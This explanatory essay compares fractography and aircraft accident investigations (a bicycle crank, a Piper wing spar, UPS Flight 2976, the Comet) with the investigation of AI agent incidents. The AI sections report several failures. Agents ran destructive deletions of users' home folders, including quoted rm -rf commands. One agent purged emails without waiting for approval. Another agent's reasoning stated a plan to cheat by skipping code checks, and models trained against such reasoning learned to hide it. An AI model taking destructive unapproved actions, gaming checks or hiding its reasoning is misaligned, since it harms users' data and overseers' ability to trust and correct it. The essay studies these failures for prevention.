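# Fractography and wreckage reconstruction compared with post-incident analysis of AI models

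## What does an investigator need to find out after a failure?

Fractography is the examination of fracture surfaces to find out how and why something broke. After a large accident, investigators combine it with wreckage reconstruction, in which they lay out or reassemble the recovered pieces to find the order in which a structure failed. Post-incident analysis of an AI model has a similar purpose, but investigators examine stored text, computer logs and the model itself. Much of this analysis concerns AI agents, which are models that act through software tools, for example by running commands on someone's computer. Engineers were already studying the fatigue of railway axles in the 1840s, whereas *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of 487 agent events, begins with disclosures from 2022.

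The *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2020), published by ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, says that a final report must establish "what happened, how it happened and why it happened". For a broken part or an agent that did damage, these become questions about sequence, mechanism and origin. The sequence is the order in which events happened. The mechanism is the process by which the failure occurred. The origin is the reason the part or agent was in a state to fail at all, which is broader than the fracture origin, the place where a crack started. An investigator can answer one of these questions well and another badly, even for something as simple as a bicycle.

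### A broken crank

A crank is the arm that joins a bicycle's pedal to the axle in the frame. The rider's foot puts a load on it, which is simply a force. Stress is that force divided by the area of metal that carries it:

stress = force ÷ area

The same push produces a higher stress where the crank arm is thin, and a still higher stress at the edge of a hole or the bottom of a scratch, where the force has to pass around the gap. Each turn of the pedals loads and unloads the crank once, which engineers call a load cycle. At 80 turns a minute, a crank goes through 4,800 cycles an hour and passes a million after a little over 200 hours of riding.

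No single one of those pushes comes near to breaking a sound crank, but repeated pushes can still break the metal by fatigue. A crack starts where the stress is high, and each further push opens it and extends it slightly. As the crack grows, less metal is left to carry the same load, so the stress on that metal rises until an ordinary push breaks the part at once. Princeton University's *Fatigue* has photographs of a bicycle spoke that failed this way, starting from its screw thread. A bicycle owner's manual on ManualsLib compares the process to bending a paper clip back and forth until it snaps. It adds that fatigue comes from use, not age, so a bicycle left in a garage does not suffer from it.

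In 2014 a cyclist wrote to the magazine of the cycling organisation Cycling UK about an aluminium crank that had snapped. He had noticed a darker area beside the fresh, clean break and wondered whether the crank had been cracked since it was made. In Cycling UK's *Broken crank*, Chris Juden replied that this was unlikely. He explained that a fatigue crack had grown gradually across the darker, smoother area before the last of the metal tore, leaving the rough, bright area. Between these two stages, a second crack had started on the opposite side of the pedal hole, and by then a hairline crack should have been visible from outside.

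That settles the sequence and the mechanism about as well as a magazine column can, but Juden was much less sure of the origin. The crack would have begun at a tiny flaw, perhaps a fragment of foundry slag inside the metal or a scratch on the surface. The most likely place was where the shoulder of the pedal's axle presses against the crank, but this rider's pedals had a smooth shoulder, and Juden would not have expected that to do enough harm. The crank was also thin around the pedal hole, like older designs that had a reputation for breaking there. A microscope might have shown whether the crack started at slag or a scratch, but not whether to attribute the failure to the scratch or to the thin design.

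### A deleted home folder

Deleting files is one of the more common ways agents do damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 207 incidents and exploits in which agents overwrote, deleted or leaked files, and 39% of them involved deletion. In 40% of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover the data, the user permanently lost some or all of it.

Matt Shumer, an AI investor, reported one such case in 2026. He gave a cleanup task to an agent in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, running the model GPT-5.6 Sol in a mode that lets the agent work largely on its own. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, a second agent, assigned to review the work, ran the command `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`. `rm -rf` deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation, and this folder was Shumer's home directory, where a Mac keeps a user's documents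 and settings. By the time he stopped the process, most of the files were gone.

In a case like this, the sequence of events comes from the transcript, the stored record of what a model was shown, wrote and did in one run. This record can be very exact. Willison (2025) noted on his blog an earlier deletion by Anthropic's agent Claude Code, where the log contained the full command that caused it: `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three items are project folders, and the last, `~/`, is shorthand for the user's entire home folder.

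Within weeks of OpenAI releasing the model in preview, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, looked into a handful of reports and published an explanation of the mechanism, which Willison (2026) reproduced. `$HOME` is a variable that holds the address of the home folder. The model would try to point it at a temporary folder, and would then delete `$HOME` itself by mistake. Shumer's case fits that description.

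Other deletions look the same from the outside but had different mechanisms. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* relayed a developer's account of an agent that mistook his profile folder for a misplaced backup and deleted it. A month later, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, a developer lost 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The agent was rebuilding a test environment and followed junctions, which are pointers to folders stored elsewhere, into the live project as if they were ordinary folders. Both stories rest on Reddit posts, and the second post has since disappeared. Still, they show that "the agent deleted the files", like "the crank broke", describes a failure without explaining its mechanism.

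Sottiaux's account of the mechanism ends with the words "honest mistake", which fairly describes what happened on the computer. An investigator who asks why this model wrote that command has to know what kind of thing a model is.

### What lies behind the command

A language model turns text into numbers, puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions, and produces a probability for every possible next word (strictly a token, which may be only part of a word). A program then usually picks the next word at random, in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how this calculation turns input into output, and they stay the same from one user to the next. The activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes, and they differ with every input.

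Because the choice is random, testing can miss a failure that later affects many customers. Suppose a model, having written the names of three project folders, gives a probability of one in ten thousand to adding `~/`. A tester who tried the task a hundred times would have a 99% chance of never seeing it, but a million runs by customers would wipe about a hundred home folders. The random choice also means that a second run from the same starting point may go differently.

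Many models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer or action. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) say investigators should have access to it. They cite a test in which an OpenAI agent's chain of thought plainly stated its plan to cheat by skipping checks on its code. They also cite evidence that penalising such passages in training can lead a model to hide the behaviour. A model generates its chain of thought word by word, like all its other text, so the chain of thought is evidence about the model's calculation, possibly good evidence, but not a direct record of it.

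A model's weights come from training, which starts with predicting enormous amounts of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, or training by reward, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of behaviour more likely. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) describes this for an earlier coding model, which practised on real programming tasks and learned to run tests repeatedly until the code passed. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and risks.) Developers don't write a rule about home folders into the weights, so any tendency a model has to be careful or careless with them is a by-product of millions of small adjustments.

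Developers can sometimes detect such a tendency from a model's behavior and train against it. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI reported that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits a user had made while the model was working. So during training, OpenAI added a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone.

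The GPT-5.6 deletions were partly due to users' settings. Sottiaux found that they mostly happened when users had given the agent full access and had switched on neither the sandbox, which confines a program to certain folders, nor the automatic review of its actions. The model's disposition may also have contributed. Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 on a habit of "assuming that actions are allowed unless they are explicitly and unambiguously prohibited". He reports that destructive behaviour occurred in 0.019% of OpenAI's internal simulations, compared with 0.003% for the previous model. This roughly sixfold rise is a good reason to suspect something in how the new model was developed, but investigators can't identify the cause from the rate alone.

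The origin of a failure can also lie in the text of a particular run. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an agent that purged the emails of a safety director at Meta. She attributed this to the agent dropping her instruction to wait for approval when it summarised its own conversation history. If she was right, the same model might have done no harm with the full conversation in its context.

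### Root causes and contributing causes

People who ask for "the cause" of a failure usually mean the root cause: the condition furthest back in the chain that someone could have put right, and without which the failure would not have happened. A contributing cause made the failure more likely, or its consequences worse, without being enough to bring it about. ICAO defines its own term, "contributing factor", by asking what would have been different in its absence. In symbols, a factor contributes to an accident if

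P(accident without the factor) < P(accident with the factor)

or if the accident would have been less severe without it. By that test the crank had several contributing factors: the flaw, the thin metal around the hole, the missing washer that might have protected the surface, perhaps the rider's habit of stamping up hills. It is hard to say which of them is the root. Nor did the industry need to know. Juden recalls that when cranks of an earlier generation kept breaking, later designs had more metal at the ends, presumably enough for scratches not to matter, and the problem went away.

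Safety investigators report several causes mainly because they want to prevent the next accident, and each cause is a place where somebody can act. ICAO gives the example of an aircraft landing on a wet runway. The airport knew the runway drained badly but had not fixed it. The controllers did not tell the crew about the standing water. The aircraft came in 16 knots above its reference speed, and the crew applied reverse thrust late. A report that named only the crew's speed would not address the drainage, which would remain a hazard for the next flight. ICAO therefore asks for both the immediate causes and the deeper, systemic ones. It also asks investigators to write "probable" when they mean probable, and to leave the causes undetermined when the evidence is too weak.

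Another consideration is blame, which is why the international pilots' federation, IFALPA, objects to the word "cause". Its paper *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023) argues that journalists often read only the paragraph under that heading, and come away with a few easily avoided errors and someone to hold responsible for them. Australia, Brazil and New Zealand are among the countries whose investigators avoid the word. Pilots have an obvious interest here because they are so often the ones blamed, but the point about prevention doesn't depend on that interest. The word remains in use, and IFALPA's own 2026 summary of the international rules, *ICAO Annex 13 at a glance*, still has "causes and/or contributing factors".

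Researchers on AI incidents have adopted some of this thinking. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of an agent incident into system factors (training, standing instructions, the software around the model), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information available) and cognitive errors (failures in how the agent handled what it had). A deleted home folder can have all three kinds of cause. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) instead gives each of 199 incidents the one root cause that fits best. "Wrong target", which includes actions on the wrong path or recipient, accounts for 25. "Unchecked authority", for drastic actions that a human process would have stopped to confirm, accounts for 27. Using one label per incident makes counting possible, and when one author rechecked 30 incidents, the label seemed right every time. But Shumer's deletion would fit either label,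 even though the first calls for better handling of folder names and the second for a compulsory confirmation.

### The contrast to be tested

The crank and the home folder suggest a general difference between the two kinds of investigation. Engineers understand the marks that a failure leaves, but the failure damages the physical evidence, and investigators can't repeat the break on the same part. After an AI incident, investigators can have the full transcript and all the model's weights and still be unsure what they mean. Either part of this contrast could be wrong, because fracture surfaces may mislead experts more often than the crank suggests, and the records of an AI incident may be incomplete or easier to interpret than they look.

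## How does a fracture surface record the way a part broke?

Chris Juden diagnosed the cyclist's crank from the look of the break. A laboratory would have started with the whole part, moved up to high magnification, and left anything that could damage the evidence until late. Parrington's *Fractography of Metals and Plastics* lists twelve steps for analysing a failure. Cleaning the fracture surface comes in the fifth, after the examiners have collected the part's history, inspected it by eye, scanned it for hidden cracks and tested the material.

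### An examination, step by step

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents. Its *Materials Laboratory Factual Report* (2019) describes the laboratory's work on a Piper PA-28R-201, a small training aircraft whose left wing spar, the main beam inside the wing, broke at Daytona Beach, Florida, in April 2018. The spar was an aluminium I-beam with a flat strip, or cap, along its top and bottom edges. Bolts through both caps held it to the centre section of the aircraft. The aircraft had made 33,276 landings.

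Before examining a fracture surface, investigators have to protect it. People who pick up a broken part tend to fit the two halves back together, which can flatten the features an examiner needs. Damp or fingerprints can also start corrosion on bare steel. Investigators therefore keep the halves apart, dry and wrapped until they reach the laboratory.

Next the examiners look at the break with the naked eye. On the Piper's lower cap, parts of the break were fairly smooth and lay at right angles to the spar's length, with curved lines across them. These features are typical of fatigue. The upper cap was rough and matt grey, as metal is when a single load tears it, and it was bent as it would be by an upward force on the wing. This already suggests that the lower cap cracked over a long period and the upper cap then broke all at once.

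Examiners find the fracture origin by following the lines on the surface back to where they converge. Here the lines led to the edges of the two outermost bolt holes in the lower cap, where black deposits covered part of the surface. To clean it, the laboratory repeatedly applied acetate tape, let it dry and peeled it off, then put the pieces in an ultrasonic bath of acetone.

The examiners then put the pieces in a scanning electron microscope (SEM), which scans a surface with a fine beam of electrons and builds a picture from the electrons that come off it. An SEM can keep the peaks and valleys of a rough surface in focus together, which an ordinary microscope can't do at high magnification. Deposits still hid part of the origins, so the examiners cleaned the fracture surface by dipping it in a hot solution of phosphoric acid and chromium trioxide. On one side of the main hole, a lip of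 bent metal still covered the edge. Every break produces two faces, and examiners can often use one when the other is damaged. They cut the opposite face out of the wreckage, cleaned it in the same way and found the origin in the bevelled rim where the hole met the underside of the spar.

Sectioning comes late because it destroys part of the evidence. The laboratory cut a slice through the cap, set it in epoxy, polished it and etched it with acid to reveal the grains, the small crystals that make up a metal. It also measured the cap's hardness, thickness and electrical conductivity. An outside laboratory pulled four specimens apart to test their strength and analysed the metal's composition. The strength and composition met the specification, and the thickness was within the drawing's limits, so a bad batch of aluminium was an unlikely explanation.

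The last step is to compare the broken part with similar parts. Another Piper from the same flight school had made 32,288 landings, and an electrical inspection after the accident found a crack at the same bolt hole. The examiners cut out the cracked piece and bent it by hand until the crack opened. The crack was 3.2 mm long and had the same curved lines as the accident spar, on a surface that no crash had damaged. They also examined a spar from a retired aircraft, built in 1978, that had flown about 2,000 hours more than the accident aircraft. It had no cracks, so flying hours alone do not explain the failure.

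### How the marks form

When a load pulls a ductile metal (one that stretches before it breaks) beyond its limit, tiny holes open around hard particles inside it. The holes grow and join until the part separates, leaving half of each hole on each face. Under a scanning electron microscope (SEM), these halves look like small cups, which fractographers call dimples. Round dimples indicate a straight pull, while dimples stretched in one direction indicate shear, in which the two sides slid past each other.

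A brittle break involves much less stretching. The crack may split each grain along a flat plane of its crystal, leaving shiny cleavage facets. This happens in metals with certain crystal structures, including ordinary steel, especially when the metal is cold or the load is sudden. Aluminium has a different crystal structure, so investigators would not have expected cleavage in the Piper's spar.

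Fast cracks in plates often leave chevrons, V-shaped ridges visible without a microscope. They form where neighbouring parts of the crack run at slightly different levels and then meet. The Vs point back towards the origin, so an investigator can follow them along a long strip of torn plate to where the crack began.

Sometimes a crack runs between the grains instead of through them. The surface then consists of intergranular facets, which are the outer faces of whole grains, and Parrington compares it to rock candy. In metals that are normally tough, intergranular fracture usually means that something had weakened the grain boundaries, such as hydrogen in the steel, faulty heat treatment, or a corrosive environment combined with stress. An investigator who finds these facets therefore has reason to check how the part was made and what it was exposed to.

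A real fracture surface may have several of these marks. On a broken main landing gear, the NTSB found a small thumbnail-shaped crack beside a filler-valve hole. The first part of the crack had the marks of fatigue, and further on it had a mixture of fatigue, overload and intergranular fracture.

Ratchet marks are small steps between fatigue cracks that started side by side on slightly different levels. Several along an edge mean that the fracture had several origins. A single bad scratch tends to start one crack, while high stress along a whole edge tends to start many, so it would have been useful to know whether the crank had several origins. The crack in the second Piper had ratchet marks, and its origins lay along the rounded rim of the bolt hole.

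The final overload zone is the area that broke last, all at once. Its size gives a rough idea of how heavily the part was loaded. If a bar under a straight pull breaks when fatigue has left only a quarter of its cross-section intact, that quarter was carrying four times the stress the whole bar would have carried. So the load was at most about a quarter of what the uncracked bar could bear, and probably less, because a crack also concentrates stress at its tip. A large final zone suggests a heavy load or a brittle material.

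### Beach marks and striations

Beach marks and striations are both curved lines that spread out around the origin of a fatigue crack, and they are easy to confuse in photographs. A beach mark is a band, visible to the naked eye, that shows where the crack front was when its growth paused or its loading or environment changed. For example, while a machine is idle, air and moisture can discolour the open part of the crack. When the machine runs again, the crack extends into clean metal, leaving a line between the two areas.

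A striation is a microscopic ridge, and each load cycle usually leaves one. As the load rises, it pulls the crack tip open and blunts it, exposing a narrow strip of new metal. As the load falls, the tip closes and sharpens again, leaving a ridge at the edge of the strip. The next cycle repeats this a little further in, so the distance between adjacent striations is the distance the crack grew in one cycle.

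Beach marks are much farther apart than striations. If two beach marks are 1 mm apart and the striations between them are 0.2 µm apart (a micrometre, µm, is a thousandth of a millimetre), 5,000 cycles separate the two beach marks. That is about an hour of pedalling for a bicycle crank, but it could be several years for an aircraft part that goes through one large cycle per flight.

Beach marks are most useful when engineers know their dates. Operators of the F-111, a military jet, periodically applied a very large load to each aircraft to show that it had no dangerous cracks. These tests left marks on any crack that was already growing. Engineers could measure the distance between marks to work out how fast the crack had grown in service between tests. A part under a steady load cycle may have no beach marks, so their absence doesn't rule out fatigue.

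### Counting the cycles

A crack can have tens of thousands of striations, and examiners don't count them one by one. They measure the spacing at several depths and calculate the total. Let a be the depth of the crack and s(a) the striation spacing at that depth. If each cycle leaves one striation, the crack advances by s(a) in one cycle, so a small amount of growth da takes

dN = da / s(a)

cycles. Adding up these small amounts from the first depth measured, a₁, to the last, a₂, gives the number of cycles in between:

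N = ∫ da / s(a), from a₁ to a₂

Take an invented crack in which the spacing rises in proportion to depth, from 0.1 µm at 1 mm to 1 µm at 10 mm. The spacing is then always one ten-thousandth of the depth, or s(a) = a / 10,000, and

N = ∫ 10,000 da / a = 10,000 × ln(10 / 1) ≈ 23,000 cycles

If every flight leaves one striation and the aircraft makes four flights a day, this comes to about 16 years. For a crack under a steady cycle, a reasonable first guess is that striation spacing is proportional to crack depth, because the severity of the stress at the crack's tip rises with the square root of its depth, and in many metals the growth per cycle rises with at least the square of that severity.

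Dividing the distance by the average of the two spacings would underestimate the crack's life, because most of the cycles occur while the crack is shallow and growing slowly. The average is 0.55 µm, and 9 mm divided by 0.55 µm is about 16,000 cycles, or 11 years. Growth from 1 mm to 2 mm covers only a ninth of the distance but takes 10,000 × ln 2, or about 6,900 cycles, which is 30% of the actual total.

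The result is also only as accurate as the measured spacing. If the true spacing is half the measured value throughout, the crack took 46,000 cycles, or nearly 32 years. If it is double, the crack took 11,500 cycles, or just under eight years. An inspector who checked the part ten years before it broke might have found the crack if the original or longer estimate is right, because it was already more than 1 mm deep, but under the shorter estimate it had not yet reached that depth.

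The calculation doesn't cover the time before the crack reached 1 mm. If the same rule held at shallower depths, growing from 0.1 mm to 1 mm would have taken another 23,000 cycles, as many as all the later growth took. But the spacing at 0.1 mm would be only 0.01 µm. According to Parrington, seeing striations normally requires magnifications of 500 to 2,500, and even at 2,500 these would appear 0.025 mm apart, too close for the eye to separate. A striation count therefore works best for dating the middle and later growth of a crack. When investigators counted striations on the fan disk from the 1989 Sioux City crash, they could compare the total with the number of flights the disk had made.

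### How researchers learned what the marks mean

Metalworkers examined broken surfaces long before anyone could see a striation. Vannoccio Biringuccio described the practice, then used to check the quality of metal, in *De la Pirotechnia* in 1540. In 1722 the French scientist René-Antoine de Réaumur published engravings of broken iron and steel, and Parrington considers Réaumur's categories of visible features essentially unchanged today. Interest in studying fractures under the microscope faded in the nineteenth century, partly because metallurgists had learned to polish and etch cross-sections instead.

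Carl Zapffe revived the method in the 1940s while studying how hydrogen makes steel brittle. He found ways to photograph rough fracture surfaces at high magnification and published the first such pictures in 1943. The word "fractography" dates from 1944. In 1951, he and a colleague, Worden, published the first image of striations, taken with a light microscope.

Electron fractography followed in the 1950s. A transmission electron microscope sends its beam through the sample, and the beam can't pass through a steel part, so researchers examined thin casts of the fracture surface instead. Scanning electron microscopes removed the need for a cast. The first dates from 1943, but companies didn't start selling one until 1965. It had a resolution of about 0.05 µm, so in the invented example above it could just have separated the striations at a depth of 1 mm. A light microscope can't separate lines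 much closer than 0.5 µm, so it would have shown no striations until the crack was about 5 mm deep.

Researchers learned how these features form by breaking specimens in machines that applied known loads, because better pictures of a ridge don't explain how it formed. Pulling a bar of ductile steel until it breaks produces dimples. Chilling a similar bar and hitting it produces cleavage facets, and filling a susceptible steel with hydrogen before loading it can produce intergranular facets. In fatigue tests, the machine records every cycle, so researchers can compare the number of cycles with the number of ridges and the growth of the crack.

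In the 1960s J. C. McMillan and R. M. N. Pelloux ran a stronger test by growing cracks under programmed sequences of varying loads. Larger load cycles leave wider striations, so researchers can match the pattern of striations to the programmed sequence. The general view now is that each striation comes from a single cycle, although some earlier research suggested that each takes many cycles to form. AI researchers test their methods in a similar way on planted-flaw models, which they train to have a known fault.

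An examiner with a broken part can therefore compare it with fracture surfaces whose cause is known, preferably in the same alloy. The comparison is weaker when the part was exposed to more varied conditions than the specimen. A laboratory bar is usually tested under one kind of load in clean air, while a wing spar is exposed to turbulence, hard landings, vibration and perhaps salt water. The second Piper was so useful partly because its crack had grown under much the same conditions as the one in the accident aircraft.

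### Where examiners can go wrong

The simplest problem is damage to the fracture surface. As a fatigue crack opens and closes, its faces can rub together for thousands of cycles before the part breaks. The origin is the oldest part of the crack, so it gets the most rubbing and has the longest time to corrode. Investigators examined eight cracked helicopter beams and found that sliding between the faces of the longest cracks had destroyed the features over large areas. On the accident Piper, the corner of the main bolt hole was still too rubbed to examine on one side after all the cleaning. The examiners did not observe that origin directly, but made a sound inference about its location from the direction of crack growth in the surrounding metal.

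Aluminium alloys usually have clear striations, but many high-strength steels have faint or patchy ones even when fatigue broke the part. The surrounding air also affects striations. A crack growing inside a piece of aluminium, cut off from moisture, can leave coarse ripples that do not correspond to single load cycles, so applying the formula for N to them would give a precise but meaningless number.

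Other marks closely resemble striations. Some steels contain alternating thin layers of iron and iron carbide, which can appear as parallel lines where a crack cuts through them. A hard particle trapped between the crack faces can leave a row of regular dents, which fractographers call tyre tracks. Parrington's test is that true striations never cross one another. This rules out some lookalikes, but parallel layers in steel would pass, so an examiner also checks whether the lines curve around the origin and whether their spacing changes with depth, as it should in a growing crack. In plastics, a single brittle break can leave curved rib marks that look much like the beach marks of metal fatigue.

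Even real striations can give a wrong total. Very small cracks often grow without leaving any. At low growth rates, several cycles may pass for each visible ridge, so the calculated number of cycles is too low. Near the end of a crack's growth, the number can be too high, because the crack also advances by tearing between striations, and dividing that extra distance by the striation spacing adds cycles that didn't happen. Small loads may not move the crack at all. In the invented example, if only three flights in four had left a striation, the same 23,000 ridges would represent about 31,000 flights, or 21 years instead of 16. A rough flight may also leave more than one striation, so investigators need the aircraft's loading history before they can convert cycles into dates.

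An examiner can also identify a fatigue crack correctly but misjudge its role. The Piper's right spar had cracked in the accident as well, and the laboratory found a small area of fatigue at one of its bolt holes, reaching about 1.2 mm from the hole. But the lines on the overload fracture led back to a different hole, where the examiners found no earlier crack. An examiner who stopped looking after finding the first striations would have misidentified where that fracture started.

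### The engine mount of UPS Flight 2976

On 4 November 2025 an MD-11F, a three-engine freighter operated by UPS, lost its left engine while taking off from Louisville, Kentucky, and crashed into buildings beyond the runway. The crash killed 15 people, three of them crew members and 12 on the ground, according to *Opening Remarks at the NTSB Investigative Hearing on UPS Flight 2976* by the NTSB's chair, Homendy (2026). A surveillance camera filmed the engine coming off with its pylon, the structure that joins the engine to the wing, but the video could not show which piece inside the mount had failed first.

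At the rear of the pylon, two metal lugs stand one behind the other, each with a large hole. A steel bearing sits in the two holes. It consists of a ball inside a ring, called the race, and a bolt through the ball connects the lugs to a bracket on the wing. Each lug had broken in two places, so the laboratory had four lug fractures to examine. After an initial cleaning, as the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes, the examiners found the following:

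| Lug | Inboard fracture | Outboard fracture |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Fatigue cracks along the hole | Overload only |
| Aft | Fatigue crack at the edge of the hole | Fatigue crack at the edge of the hole |

The three fractures with fatigue cracks also had areas of overload. The fourth had no sign of earlier cracking, so the simplest explanation is that it broke when the weakened metal elsewhere could no longer carry its share of the load.

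The fire after the crash had reached the bearing, which had stayed attached to the wing, but the laboratory could still examine its fracture. In January 2026 the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* reported that the bearing's race had split into a front and a rear half. Fatigue cracks had started around the race's entire circumference, at the edge of a groove on the inside, and had grown outwards across about 75% of the fracture surface. The rest of the surface had broken from overload. Cracks starting all the way round suggest that the groove raised the stress, since a single scratch or speck of slag would more likely have started a crack in one place.

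The marks on one part don't show whether it cracked before another part, but the investigators also had evidence from other aircraft. AVweb's *NTSB*, a news report on the first day of the board's hearing in May 2026, describes an animation in which the race cracks first, then the lugs crack and break. A UPS engineering director testified to the same sequence, according to Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026). The board had found ten other bearing failures on MD-11s in service. In at least one reported bearing problem, the lugs had bent apart by 0.7 mm, but an inspection found no cracks in them. After the accident, UPS found broken races on three of its 26 MD-11s. So a race can evidently break well before the lugs fail, and the aircraft can keep flying in the meantime.

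How long the lugs had been cracked matters because mechanics last did a detailed visual inspection of the mount in October 2021, four years before the crash. A reliable striation count could help show whether the cracks were large enough to find by then, but neither the preliminary report nor the January update gives one. The aircraft had made 21,043 flights, and the special inspection for cracks in the lugs was not due until 29,200. That limit had once been 19,900. Aviation Week reports that Boeing, which had taken over the MD-11's original manufacturer, applied in 2014 to extend it, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed. In 2007, a maintenance company had found a cracked lug on an MD-11 with only 6,058 flights.

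Boeing had treated that discovery as a bearing problem. It told the FAA that its analysis of the lug crack showed "practically no growth", and that if one lug failed, the other would hold. It designed a new bearing without the groove and recommended it to airlines in 2008, in a letter that did not mention the cracked lug. An updated letter in 2011 described four failed races, all broken at the groove, but still allowed airlines to fit the old design. UPS decided after each letter that it did not need to act. ABC News' *UPS never required inspection of part that failed before engine flew off* (2026) describes documents in which the airline argued that it had relied on Boeing's assurance that a broken bearing would not endanger a flight.

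Aviation Week states that fatigue cracking from the groove caused the accident. The NTSB has been more careful, and its web page on the investigation, *UPS Flight 2976 Crash During Takeoff* (2026), describes the information there as preliminary. In July 2026, ABC News expected the final report late in the year or early in 2027. The physical sequence is fairly clear, but the history of Boeing's decisions is less so. The company no longer has the analysis it made after the first known bearing failure, in 2002. A Boeing director told investigators that he did not know how his predecessors had evaluated the incidents behind the 2011 letter.

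## How far back have physical investigations traced a failure?

The NTSB is still investigating the UPS crash, but three older investigations are complete, and some traced the failure further back than others. After two Comet airliners broke up in 1954, British investigators traced one of the accidents to a crack at a particular bolt hole. The NTSB traced the 1989 crash of United Airlines Flight 232 to a flaw in the titanium of an engine disk. It also established that a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800, which broke up off New York in 1996, but not what set off the explosion.

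### The Comet's return to service

The Comet, built by the British company de Havilland, was the first jet airliner to carry passengers. It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of its day, and its cabin held air at 57 kilopascals above the pressure outside. Each flight inflated the cabin and let it down again, which is one load cycle. In a plain cylinder, the stress around the skin is

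stress = pressure difference × radius ÷ skin thickness

The Comet's cabin had a radius of 1.6 m and a skin 0.71 mm thick over most of its area, so cabin pressure produced a stress of about 128 megapascals (MPa) in the skin. The aluminium alloy could take about 450 MPa in a single pull, according to the metallurgist Withey's *The Real Story of the Comet Disasters* (2019). But the stress was higher around windows and hatches, just as it was around the pedal hole in the crank, so the margin there was smaller than these figures suggest.

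The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) describes the loss of a Comet on 10 January 1954. The aircraft was climbing out of Rome on its way to London. At about 27,000 feet, its captain was talking by radio to another aircraft when he broke off in mid-sentence. The Comet fell into the sea near Elba, and all 35 people on board died. It had made 1,290 pressurised flights.

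The airline BOAC stopped its Comet services at once. A committee from the airline, de Havilland and the Air Registration Board, which certified British aircraft, drew up a list of possible causes. The list included vibrating control surfaces, gusts, faults in the controls, fatigue in the wing, a burst window and an engine fire. The committee thought fire was the most likely cause, but it ordered modifications against all of them. Lord Brabazon, the board's chairman, wrote that these covered "every possibility that imagination has suggested".

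Nobody on the committee suspected the main structure of the cabin. Gusts load a wing many times in a flight, whereas pressure loads the cabin once, so the wing seemed much more likely to fail from fatigue. De Havilland had also pressurised a test section of the cabin about 18,000 times before it cracked at a window corner, well beyond the 10,000 or so flights the company expected a Comet to make in its life.

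Passenger flights resumed on 23 March. The Royal Navy had brought up the engines and the centre of the wing only eight days earlier, and the front of the cabin was still on the seabed. On 8 April a second Comet, on charter to South African Airways, crashed into the sea near Naples, killing 21 people. Like the first, it was near the top of its climb out of Rome. It had made only 900 pressurised flights. The water was about 1,000 m deep, too deep for salvage, so searchers recovered only floating bodies, seats and other debris.

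The court blamed nobody for the return to service. No country made a practice of grounding every aircraft of a type after one unexplained accident, and the experts had dealt with everything they then thought dangerous. That is a fair defence of the people involved, but the method was weak because modifying an aircraft to address suspected causes protects passengers only if the real cause is among them.

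### A burst in a water tank

The government gave the investigation to the Royal Aircraft Establishment (RAE), its research centre at Farnborough. The RAE's director, Arnold Hall, had two similar accidents to explain and little wreckage to examine, and the fleet had already been modified to guard against the obvious causes. On 18 April he decided to test a complete cabin for fatigue, as one of several lines of inquiry. He used another Comet, G-ALYU, withdrawn from airline service.

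The engineers used water instead of air because compressed air stores a lot of energy. If a Comet's cabin burst while full of air, it would explode like a 500 lb bomb and destroy the evidence of where the break began. Water hardly compresses, so the pressure drops almost as soon as a crack opens. The RAE put the cabin in a tank and filled both together so that the weight of the water inside would not strain the structure. Pumps then forced more water into the cabin and let it out again, while hydraulic rams bent the wings to simulate gusts. By Withey's account, the equipment simulated a two-hour flight in five minutes. At that rate, 1,825 flights take a little over six days.

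Every thousand flights or so, the engineers raised the pressure to a third above the normal level. During one of these checks in June, the cabin burst at the corner of an escape hatch. The court's text gives the total as 3,060 flights, real and simulated, but its captions give 3,057. The lower figure is probably exact, because Wanhill, Molent and Barter (2016), in *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity*, count 1,231 cycles in service and 1,825 in the tank before the final check, which brings the total to 3,057. Algae in the water had discoloured part of the fracture, so the crack must have been open for several cycles before the cabin burst.

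The RAE still had to explain why de Havilland's specimen had lasted about six times as long. After the burst, it attached strain gauges, which measure how far metal stretches, near the corners of the windows, and estimated a stress of 297 MPa at the very edge under normal pressure. De Havilland had calculated about 190 MPa, but as an average over a strip two or three inches wide. The two figures did not contradict each other, but the average was a poor guide to where a crack would start.

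Before its fatigue test, de Havilland had also pressurised the same specimen to twice the normal level to show that it was strong enough. The calculated stress at the edge of a window was 594 MPa, more than the alloy could bear, but in practice the metal at the corners yielded and stretched permanently. When the pressure fell, the surrounding skin sprang back and squeezed the stretched metal, so in later cycles the corners started out in compression and reached a lower peak tension. This made the specimen more resistant to fatigue than the aircraft carrying passengers.

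The court considered this at least a partial explanation, though nobody could prove it directly. A stiff bulkhead near the specimen's windows may also have changed the stresses there. British rules soon required manufacturers to fatigue-test a cabin that had not been through strength tests (Aerossurance, *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*, 2017).

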